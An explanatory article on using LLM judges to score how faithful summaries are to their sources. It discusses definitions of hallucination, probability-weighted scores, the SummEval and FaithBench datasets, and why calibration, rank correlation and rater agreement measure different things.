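# Using LLM judges to evaluate the faithfulness of summaries: what absolute scores mean and how far they can be calibrated

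## Faithfulness, summaries and the LLM judge

Large language models (LLMs) now summarize news stories, meetings, reports and much else, but they sometimes change a date, merge two people into one or add a fact that has no basis in the original. Checking every summary by hand is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often use another LLM as a judge. The LLM judge receives the original text (the source) and the summary, and rates how faithful the summary is, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. This rating is an absolute score because the judge rates one summary alone instead of comparing it with others.

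Take a two-sentence news item and a summary of it:

> *Source:* The council approved a £2.4 million bridge repair on Tuesday. Work begins in May and will take six months.
>
> *Summary:* On Tuesday the council approved a £2.4 million bridge repair. Work starts in May and will take eight months.

The summary matches the source on the council, the sum, the day and the starting month. Only the duration is wrong.

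### What faithfulness means

A summary is faithful when its source supports every statement in it. It may reword the source or state what can be inferred from it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count neither as hallucination, their term for any part of a summary that the source does not support. According to Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, though they also find that the people who label summaries often don't apply the rule that strictly. Under this rule, the bridge summary is unfaithful because of one word.

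Factuality, unlike faithfulness, is about whether a summary is true of the world. If the reporter misheard and the repair really will take eight months, the summary is true even though it is unfaithful to the article. A summary that said "six months" would be faithful but false. In a real example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article about the race for London mayor did not mention the year of the election, but the journalist's own one-sentence summary and a language model's summary both included "2016". They call this a factual hallucination because the year is correct but does not come from the article.

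Researchers have long disagreed about whether to forgive such additions. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that they could do so. This tolerance would have excused few of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected. Their trained annotators marked up summaries of 500 articles, with four from automatic systems and one from a journalist for each article. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were false. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still disagree over the definition. The annotation guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) let raters consult credible outside references for general knowledge that the source presupposes. A judge prompt in *Cross-Lingual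 LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) requires evidence from the source only. An addition like "2016" could get full marks under the guidelines and lose points under the prompt.

An unfaithful statement either contradicts the source or lacks support in it. "Eight months" contradicts the source, where the figure is six. If the summary had added that the bridge dates from 1932, that claim would lack support, because the source contains nothing for or against it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) uses the field's usual names, intrinsic hallucination for a contradiction and extrinsic hallucination for a claim that can't be verified from the source. In its example, the source describes an earthquake in 2020. Moving the earthquake to 2015 is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a flood that the source never mentions is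 an extrinsic one.

Maynez and colleagues made this distinction slightly differently, based on where the material came from. One system in their study wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as a likely rival candidate but, by their account, does not confirm that he had ever been mayor. They still class the error as intrinsic, because the system built it from names and terms in the article. If errors were classified by whether they contradict the article, this one could fall into the other class. The difference matters when a scoring guide treats contradictions as worse than unsupported additions, as some do.

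Faithfulness is also separate from completeness and fluency. "The council approved a bridge repair" is entirely faithful, although it omits the cost, the day and the schedule. A badly written summary can be faithful too. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which presents a dataset of news summaries with human ratings, shows a summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. The summary contains the phrase "camera camera camera". Three experts gave it an average of 5.0 out of 5 for consistency, SummEval's name for faithfulness, and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency and 2.8 for fluency. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers mistook clumsy repetition for factual error, so the distinction is hard to apply, at least for people without training.

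### How a judge produces a number

The judge starts from a prompt. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, print theirs in full, and it is typical of the careful ones. It opens with a short description of the task. Then comes the criterion, copied from SummEval: a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails. A rubric follows, meaning a written description of each point on the scale:

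- 5: the article fully supports all claims.
- 4: at most one minor imprecision, short of a factual error.
- 3: one clear distortion or unsupported claim.
- 2: several such claims.
- 1: pervasive hallucination, or claims that directly contradict the article.

After the rubric, the prompt lists the steps to take (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score), then gives the article and the summary. It ends with a form whose last line is "Consistency:", and the model writes the score next. The bridge summary seems to fit both level 3, since it has one clear error, and level 1, since that error contradicts the source.

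Other prompts give much less guidance. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) asked for a faithfulness rating from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without defining faithfulness. Their prompt had no rubric and only one worked example, in which a faithful summary receives a 5.

The simplest way to read out the score is to take the digit that the model writes. The alternative uses the fact that a language model does not go straight to a digit. It first computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" are available before the model writes anything. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed averaging the digits with these probabilities as weights:

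$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s) \times s$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of the digit $s$. Haldar and colleagues rescale the five probabilities so that they add up to 1 and ignore all other tokens. With invented probabilities for the bridge summary, the calculation runs as follows:

| Digit $s$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $p(s)$ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
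| $p(s) \times s$ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 3.63 |

The weighted average is 3.63. A program that takes the most probable digit would record a 3. Haldar and colleagues round the weighted average to the nearest whole number, which gives 4 here. The model, the prompt and the summary are the same in all three cases.

Liu and colleagues had two reasons for the averaging. On some tasks one digit dominates, often the 3 on a five-point scale, so the scores hardly vary. Models also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many summaries tied. The weighted average breaks those ties, although rounding it brings many of them back. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On SummEval's consistency ratings, the averaging raised the correlation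 between the judge and human raters only slightly, from 0.361 to 0.386 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.501 to 0.507 for GPT-4, both OpenAI models of the time.

OpenAI did not release token probabilities for GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each prompt and estimated each digit's probability from its frequency. An average of 20 digits can only change in steps of 0.05, and it is noisy. With the probabilities in the table, its standard error would be about 0.2 points, so a second batch of 20 answers could easily give 3.4 or 3.8.

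### The first LLM ratings

Until 2023, automatic checks of faithfulness relied mostly on purpose-built tools. Some were classifiers trained on deliberately corrupted sentences. Others generated questions from the summary, answered them from the source, and compared the answers. In March 2023 several groups tried general-purpose chat models instead. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on SummEval as a rater of four qualities, including consistency. Liu and colleagues posted G-Eval on 29 March.

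The same month, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, looked at faithfulness alone. They gave ChatGPT three tasks: answer yes or no to whether a summary is consistent with its article, pick the more consistent of two summary sentences, and rate a summary's consistency from 1 to 10. The rating task came partly from the yes-or-no task, where ChatGPT sometimes answered "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent". Luo and colleagues counted these answers as "inconsistent", but also took them as a sign that the model could distinguish degrees of inconsistency. Their rating prompt reserved 10 for summaries with only entailed statements and did not describe the scores between 1 and 10.

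ChatGPT generally did better than the older tools on all three tasks. However, Luo and colleagues found that it tended to judge a summary faithful if its wording resembled the article's, even when the meaning differed. They also found that it sometimes reasoned incorrectly and did not always follow the answer format.

In November 2023, Fu and colleagues reported much weaker results from a bare 1-to-5 prompt that did not define faithfulness. They tested it on FRANK, a benchmark in which people had marked the types of error in 2,250 summaries. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with the human annotations of factual errors. For circumstance errors, which would presumably include a wrong duration, the correlation was 0.0004. Part of the contrast with the March papers is probably due to Fu and colleagues' use of partial correlations, which remove the effects of the dataset and the system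 that wrote each summary. A judge that can only distinguish worse systems from better ones gets no credit under this method, but it can get substantial credit under an ordinary correlation. The lack of a definition of faithfulness may also have lowered the correlations. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, and nobody would use these particular models as judges today.

### SummEval

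Much of this work, old and new, relies on the same human ratings, from a dataset called SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 articles at random from the test set of CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories, and collected a summary of each from 16 automatic systems, 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written papers on summarization. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where they had strong approval records.

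The correlation between the average expert score and the average crowd score was close to 0. Most later studies sensibly take the experts' scores as the standard, though the experts did not agree much at first either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.41 in the first round. They then reviewed the cases where they differed by more than two points, this time seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise came from correcting plain mistakes, but some may have come from the three experts adjusting their scores towards each other's, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

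Most of the summaries in SummEval are faithful. The systems that produced them date from 2017 to 2019, and many copied sentences from the article or stayed close to its wording, which leaves little room for factual error. Most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. The human-written summaries that came with the news stories averaged only 4.47, because they often contained links and teasers for other articles. Of the 1,280 summaries that Haldar and colleagues used to train their statistical models, 1,155 had a median expert rating of 4 or 5. A judge that answered 5 every time would therefore look fairly accurate on this dataset. Haldar and colleagues warn that the summaries have more surface errors than current models would make, so a judge's accuracy on SummEval may not predict its accuracy on the summaries that people now want to check.

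Researchers still use it in late 2026 because no other dataset has as many ratings per summary. Haldar and colleagues tested two open-weight judges of about 27 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. On consistency, Gemma 3's agreement with the median expert was 0.65 and Qwen 3.5's was 0.55, again on Krippendorff's alpha. A single expert's agreement with the other two averaged 0.75. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 smaller open-weight models rate all 1,600 summaries. They fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion, then measured how far the ratings differed from its predictions. On consistency, the LLM judges' ratings differed by more than the typical amount for 75% of the summaries, the highest share for any of the four criteria.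 For the human raters, the share was 51%.

So judges of this kind pick up something that experts also see, but their ratings are least predictable for faithfulness. These figures don't establish what an individual rating means, such as what someone can conclude about a summary that a judge rates 4 out of 5.

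## What a number on the scale can stand for

A rating of 4 out of 5 could mean that the source supports about four fifths of the summary, that the judge found one minor error, or that the judge assigns a fairly high probability to the summary having no errors. People call all of these faithfulness scores, but they are different quantities, and the bridge summary gets a different number under almost every one.

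### Five quantities with one name

The bridge summary makes five claims: the council approved a bridge repair, it did so on Tuesday, the repair costs £2.4 million, work starts in May, and the work will take eight months. The source supports all but the last, so the share of supported claims is 4/5, or 0.8. This figure depends on the unit. If we count sentences instead of claims, the share is only 0.5, because the second of the two sentences gives the wrong duration.

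The all-or-nothing verdict is 1 if the source supports every claim and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.

A rubric level is a position on a described scale. On Haldar and colleagues' rubric, the bridge summary gets a 3, or a 1 if the judge applies the clause about contradictions. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 rescales the levels to run from 0 to 1, so the 3 becomes 0.5 and the 1 becomes 0.

A score can also be the probability that the summary is faithful. Some of the older tools that Luo and colleagues compared with ChatGPT used a classifier to estimate how likely it was that the article entailed the summary. This number describes the judge's uncertainty rather than the amount of error. A judge that noticed the "eight" should give the bridge summary a probability of practically 0, while one that missed it might give it 0.95. If the probabilities are right, four in five of the summaries with a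 probability of 0.8 contain no error, whereas every summary with a share of 0.8 contains at least one.

Finally, a score can record the severity of the worst error, regardless of how many others there are. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of LLM summaries with human labels, grades errors as benign, questionable or unwanted. A contradiction such as "eight months" is unwanted, the most severe grade.

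| Quantity | Bridge summary | Average over many summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric level | 3 of 5 (0.5 rescaled) | Meaningful only if the steps are equal |
| Share of supported claims | 0.8 | Average share |
| All-or-nothing verdict | 0 | Pass rate |
| Probability of being faithful | Near 0, if the judge sees the error | Expected pass rate, if the probabilities are right |
| Severity of worst error | Unwanted | None; only counts of each label |

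### Which scores allow averaging

Rubric levels and severity labels are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the steps between them need not be the same size. Averaging scores treats the steps as equal, but in Haldar and colleagues' rubric, the step from 5 to 4 is an imprecision too small to be a factual error, while the step from 4 to 3 is the first real error.

Suppose one summarizer gets two 3s, and another gets a 5 and a 1. Both average 3. Someone who discards every summary with an error would prefer the second summarizer, because half of its output is usable. Someone who can tolerate one error but not pervasive invention would prefer the first. The scores alone therefore can't determine which summarizer is better, because that depends on which errors the user can accept.

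Haldar and colleagues use the median of the three experts' ratings as their standard, and a median depends only on the order of the ratings. They also measure agreement with a coefficient designed for ordered categories. However, they compute the judge's score as a probability-weighted average of the digits, which assumes that the steps between digits are equal.

Converting verbal ratings to numbers sometimes has little effect on a study's conclusions. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used this conversion to study whether LLM judges favor their own output, and they list it as a limitation. When they repeated the analysis with a statistical model that uses only the order of the ratings, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favored their own answers.

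Shares can be averaged across summaries in two ways. If one summary has one error in five claims and another has one in 20, their shares of error-free claims are 0.8 and 0.95. The mean of these shares is 0.875, which describes a typical summary. Pooling the claims gives 23 out of 25, or 0.92, which describes a typical claim.

### How length changes the verdict

The all-or-nothing verdict gets harder to pass as a summary gets longer. If the source supports each claim with probability $p$, independently of the others, a summary with $n$ claims passes with probability

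$$P(\text{pass}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.98$, a 5-claim summary passes 90% of the time and a 20-claim summary only 67%, although the expected share of supported claims is 0.98 in both cases. To pass 90% of the time with 20 claims, a summarizer would need $p$ to be about 0.995. Comparing pass rates therefore favors whichever system writes less. The share has the opposite weakness, because padding improves it. Fifteen more correct claims would raise the bridge summary's share from 0.8 to 0.95 with the duration still wrong.

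Real errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people may repeat the mistake in several claims, and when errors cluster like this, more summaries pass than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where a summary's claims are either all right or all wrong, 98% of summaries would pass, whatever their length.

Even for recent models, the share of summaries containing an error can be much larger than the share of unfaithful sentences. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two annotators label 2,044 sentences from 412 LLM summaries, about five sentences each. They found 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful. If these errors were independent, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

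Zhang and colleagues tested how strictly people apply the all-or-nothing rule, using four benchmarks with one human verdict per summary. They had five open-weight LLMs judge every sentence of each summary, then combined the judgements by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule because a single 0 makes the result 0, or the mean, which gives partial credit. The human verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

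A single false alarm from the judge turns the minimum to 0, so errors by the judge could produce the same pattern. To test this, Zhang and colleagues checked the judges against hand-labelled sentences and found error rates too low to invalidate the comparison. They also found that, depending on the benchmark, all five judges rejected the same sentence or sentences, or at least one sentence each, in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five had rejected and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. So a human label of "faithful" sometimes means "mostly faithful", and longer summaries leave more room for errors that the label doesn't reflect.

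### What real instructions ask for

SummEval defines consistency as an all-or-nothing property but scores it from 1 to 5. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) includes a judge prompt that repeats this definition and requires a score from 1 to 5, without describing any of the scores. The definition implies what a 5 means, but the judge has to decide what the other four scores mean.

The human experts had to fill in the same gap, and they don't seem to have used the scale to measure the share of details that are correct. One of the palace guard summaries that Fabbri and colleagues print says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and a badly placed pronoun makes it sound as if the tourist slipped. Most of its other details match the story, yet the experts gave it an average of 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4. *TRUE* (2022), which converts several datasets to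 yes-or-no labels, counts a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, so a summary with two 5s and a 4 is labeled inconsistent despite its average of 4.67.

With Luo and colleagues' rating prompt, the score is closer to the share of the summary's information that the article supports. The prompt defines consistency as "how much information included in the summary is present in the source article", so the bridge summary should get about 8 out of 10. The same summary would fail their yes-or-no prompt, which requires the article to support all the information. They also compared the 1-to-10 ratings with two human standards, the averaged expert ratings from SummEval and a score from FRANK that combines yes-or-no labels for each sentence.

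Spiliopoulou and colleagues use phrases instead of digits. Their judge explains its reasoning and then picks one of five, from "none is faithful" through "approximately half is faithful" to "all is faithful". The phrases roughly measure the share of the content that is faithful, so the bridge summary gets "most is faithful", or 0.75 if the phrases are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. But their example of low faithfulness is an answer that gets a meeting's weekday and time right and only moves the date from January 2 to January 3. By a count of details, most of that answer is faithful too. The example seems to be based on the all-or-nothing rule, or on a sense of which details matter, rather than on the share that the scale measures.

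The question given to human raters also allows information that common sense can easily supply, but the judge's prompt does not include this clause. All three human raters gave the same faithfulness rating 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. When nearly every answer gets the top rating, raters can agree often without agreeing much on which answers are worse.

Commercial tools can hide the original scale. Comet's *Summarization consistency*, a documentation page for its evaluation tool Opik, describes a judge that gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the tool divides by 10. The judge model first expands its instructions into a rubric, so the meaning of an 8 depends largely on the rubric it writes. The user sees that 8 as 0.8, which is also the bridge summary's share of supported claims, although the judge may not have counted any claims. The page also says the score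 measures how faithfully the summary preserved key facts, which might lead a judge to take off points for omissions, even though those are a matter of completeness.

### Hard cases

Bao and colleagues wrote their labels for cases that a yes-or-no verdict handles badly. A benign hallucination is clearly absent from the source, but common sense, logic or world knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it. A questionable case is one people would disagree about. An unwanted hallucination contradicts the source or adds something that is neither inferable nor true.

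A summary can add a detail that is true and harmless, such as "Joe Biden" where the source has "President Biden visited Japan today". Bao and colleagues call this addition benign, but under a strict standard the summary scores 0. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies such additions in question answering, where a short reference answer takes the place of the source. By its definitions, a true addition makes an answer unfaithful to the reference but leaves it factually correct.

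The choice between factual correctness and faithfulness affects judges' verdicts. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then gave LLM judges a prompt based on each standard. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the factual-correctness prompt led to better agreement with the human labels and a smaller proportion of false alarms. They don't recommend that prompt for summaries, where people often want to measure faithfulness. A judge that accepts the "Joe" in a summary may be checking factual correctness when it should be checking faithfulness.

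A reasonable inference is harder to classify. In one example from Bao and colleagues, the source lists a university's share of minority students and the 90 countries its international students come from, and the summary says that the student body is diverse. They label this a benign hallucination, but it could count as fully faithful under the previous section's definition, which allows whatever a reader can infer from the source.

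They are much stricter about a lost hedge. Changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat" counts as "unwanted", even though it drops only one word, while rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is only "questionable". On a rubric like Haldar and colleagues', a lenient judge might call the lost hedge a minor imprecision and give a 4.

The case that matters most in practice may be a single dangerous error in a long summary. Suppose a medical summary makes 20 claims, one of which turns a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg. The share of supported claims is 0.95, the yes-or-no verdict is 0, and the rubric gives a 3 or a 1. Bao and colleagues' scheme would label the error "unwanted", but it would give the same label to another of their examples, where the source mentions ordering a pizza and the summary adds that it is yummy. Their grades measure how clearly unacceptable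 an error is. None of the scales in this section accounts for the harm an error could do, so anyone who wants dose errors to count for more has to write that into the rubric.

### How far people agree on the labels

Bao and colleagues took articles from a public hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara, keeping those whose summaries five automatic detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, had disagreed about. Removing noisy articles left 66, each summarized by ten LLMs, for a total of 660 summaries. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful passages. Two or three people labelled each summary, and each person's label for the whole summary was the worst label they had given any part of it.

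The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for distinguishing consistent from unwanted summaries, 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. As with SummEval's experts, the final figures measure agreement after discussion, and annotators who had not conferred would probably agree less.

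The order of the labels is odd as a scale of faithfulness. From best to worst it runs consistent, benign, questionable, unwanted. By definition a benign case is clearly a hallucination and a questionable one may not be, so a strict reader would swap them. The order makes sense as a scale of how much a reader would mind. Where someone draws the line between pass and fail then changes the results, as these failure rates show:

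| Summarizer | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

Counting benign additions as failures changes the ranking of the ten models. GPT-3.5 Turbo overtakes GPT-4o, which otherwise ranks first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to joint seventh. These models are old, and the rates apply only to deliberately difficult articles.

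Ding and colleagues consider the benign and questionable labels too vague. They relabelled summaries of many of the same articles, adding newer models, and replaced "benign" with a narrower category for sentences that follow from the source only when it is combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a web page for that knowledge. For example, one summary describes a golfer as winning the Masters, but the article mentions only a green jacket, the winner's prize. About 9% of all sentences fell into this category, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous in their wording. For GPT-5, the two groups together made up 16% of sentences, and another 6% were plainly unfaithful. Its error rate per sentence is therefore 6% if neither group counts as an error and 22% if both do.

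Automatic detectors did badly on FaithBench at first. Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries that a detector classifies correctly. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%, while guessing would score 50%. The scores were low partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, which is bound to lower those detectors' scores. By May 2025, a majority vote of three LLM judges in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) had reached 80.7% on the same benchmark.

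GPT-5 reached 82.5% on Ding and colleagues' sentences, but only after they set aside the gray-zone cases, and it still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. When Ding and colleagues put those cases back and asked LLM judges to use all the categories, the judges identified few of the sentences that depend on outside knowledge and mostly classed them as faithful.

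## Calibration, ranking and agreement are different properties

After deciding what a faithfulness score should measure, evaluators can compare the judge's scores with a standard, usually human labels. Most studies report the result as a correlation. A high correlation means the judge puts summaries in much the same order as the standard does, but it doesn't show whether a summary the judge scored 4 should have received that score.

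### Calibration needs a named standard

A judge is calibrated when the summaries that get a particular score have that value, on average, on the standard. If $S$ is the judge's score and $T$ is the standard, this means

$$E[T \mid S = s] = s$$

for every score $s$ that the judge gives. The left side is the average of $T$ over all summaries with the score $s$. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, use this definition. They point out that some earlier papers used the word "calibration" without this meaning, for methods that they tested mainly by rank correlation with human ratings.

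The definition requires a choice of $T$. In the summarization experiments of Liu, Brahma and Henao, $T$ is the score from another automatic evaluator, FineSurE, so summaries with a calibrated score of 0.85 have an average FineSurE score of 0.85. If FineSurE's scores are too high, the calibrated scores are too. If $T$ is an expert rating, summaries with a calibrated score of 4 have an average expert rating of 4. If $T$ is a yes-or-no human verdict, with 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful, people should judge four in five summaries with a calibrated score of 0.8 to be faithful.

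A judge can be calibrated to one of these standards and badly miscalibrated to another. For example, a judge whose score is always the exact share of supported claims is calibrated to that share, but every summary it scores 0.8 contains an unsupported claim and so fails the all-or-nothing rule.

A judge's agreement with "human ratings" can also depend on which humans gave them. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes rate the SummEval summaries, then compared their scores separately with the experts' and the crowd workers' ratings. For consistency, the largest judge had a correlation of 0.605 with the experts and 0.025 with the crowd. No judge's correlation with the crowd exceeded 0.053. One crowd worker's consistency ratings had a correlation of 0.628 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were not answering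 at random. But their ratings depended partly on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the two groups' procedures differed in that only the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating.

Calibration does put a condition on the correlation. If a judge is calibrated, the covariance of $S$ and $T$ equals the variance of $S$, and so

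$$\text{corr}(S, T) = \frac{\text{SD}(S)}{\text{SD}(T)}$$

where SD is the standard deviation. A judge with a correlation of 0.025 with the crowd could therefore be calibrated to the crowd's ratings only if its scores varied a fortieth as much as theirs. It would have to give nearly every summary the same score.

### Two judges with the same ranking

Suppose people rate four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A gives the same scores, and judge B gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both have a perfect rank correlation with the human ratings. If a company publishes every summary that scores at least 4, it will publish half of them with judge A and a quarter with judge B. Judge B is not calibrated, because the average human rating at each of its scores is one point higher than the score.

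Two more judges help separate the other properties. Judge C gives every summary 3.5. Judge D gives 2.5 to the two worse summaries and 4.5 to the two better ones.

| Judge | Scores | Calibrated? | Rank correlation | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Pass at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No, one point low | 1 | 0.77 | 1 of 4 |
| C | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | Yes | Undefined | 0 | 0 of 4 |
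| D | 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 4.5 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 2 of 4 |

Judge C is calibrated because the average human rating of the four summaries is 3.5, but it has no discrimination, meaning its scores don't separate good summaries from bad ones. It passes none of the summaries, although people gave two of them at least a 4. Calibration only guarantees that scores are right on average, so anyone applying a threshold also needs discrimination.

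Judge D discriminates between the better pair and the worse pair but not between the summaries within each pair, so it has lower resolution than judge A. Adding a point to all of judge B's scores would make them identical to judge A's, but no adjustment to judge D's scores could recover the missing distinctions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar limit for a GPT-5 judge with 20 score levels. A correction that kept the scores in order raised the judge's accuracy on the direction of comparisons only from 66.3% to 66.5%. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), most of the correction methods brought the scores closer to the human ratings, but the median rank correlation was 0.494 both before and after correction.

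### What agreement statistics add

Absolute agreement means that two raters give the same numbers, and one common measure of it is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC splits the variance of the ratings into three parts: differences between summaries, differences between the raters' averages, and everything else. In the version that measures absolute agreement,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

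For judge B and the human ratings, the three variances are 1.67, 0.5 and 0, so the ICC is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. The one-point difference between the raters lowers the ICC but doesn't affect an ordinary correlation, which is still 1.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated differently but has the same sensitivity. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same summary and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the summaries. With squared differences, judge B has a $D_o$ of 1 and a $D_e$ of 3.43, so its alpha is 0.71.

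Neither coefficient measures calibration directly. Judge C, for example, is calibrated but has an ICC of 0. Both coefficients also depend on how much the summaries differ in quality, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared the average scores of six LLMs with those of 12 graduate students on a scale from 0 to 5. The two averages differed by about half a point both on 25 items from SummEval and on 25 items from a sentence-similarity benchmark, but the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentence pairs. The summaries probably differed less in quality, so an error of half a point was larger relative to the differences between them.

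*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability statistic can depend heavily on how much the judged answers differ in quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten required elements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, even though 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu argues that anyone who wants to use a judge for pass-or-fail decisions should measure its errors against correct labels. Here, those errors showed a leniency that the coefficient could not reveal, since the judge marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present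 but only 0.1% of the present elements as missing.

Comparing rank correlation with absolute agreement can show whether judges differ in severity or in which answers they prefer. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, two of the three judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but agreed least of any pair on the level of the scores. They differed mainly in severity. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the rank correlations between three judges were nearly the same as their alphas, and on one metric alpha was only 0.42. These judges disagreed about which answers were better, so making one of them uniformly stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests both properties, first with a correlation and then with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

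### Separating severity from quality

Educational researchers have long had to compare students whose essays were marked by different examiners. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each rater from the same ratings. Cong and colleagues use this version for SummEval:

$$\ln \frac{p_{c+1}}{p_c} = q - r - d - t_c$$

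Here $p_c$ is the probability that a rater gives a summary the score $c$ on one criterion. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks $c+1$ instead of $c$, for example a 5 instead of a 4. Four terms determine these odds:

- $q$ is the quality of the summary. Better summaries are more likely to get the higher score.
- $r$ is the severity of the rater.
- $d$ is the severity of the criterion, or how hard it is to get a high score for, say, consistency compared with fluency.
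- $t_c$ is the threshold between the scores $c$ and $c+1$. The steps have separate thresholds, so going from 4 to 5 can be harder than going from 3 to 4.

Suppose, for illustration, that the values are 2 for the summary's quality, 0.5 for the criterion and 0.5 for the step from 4 to 5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1, so a 5 is about 2.7 times as likely. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the two scores are equally likely, even though the summary's quality is the same.

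The estimated severities are relative. Cong and colleagues set the average severity in each panel to zero, so if all their LLM judges were equally lenient, the estimates would not show it. Comparing judges with people requires a common scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) created one for hate speech by fixing the scores of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from human ratings. All nine of its LLMs were less severe than the median human, which here means they labeled comments hateful more readily.

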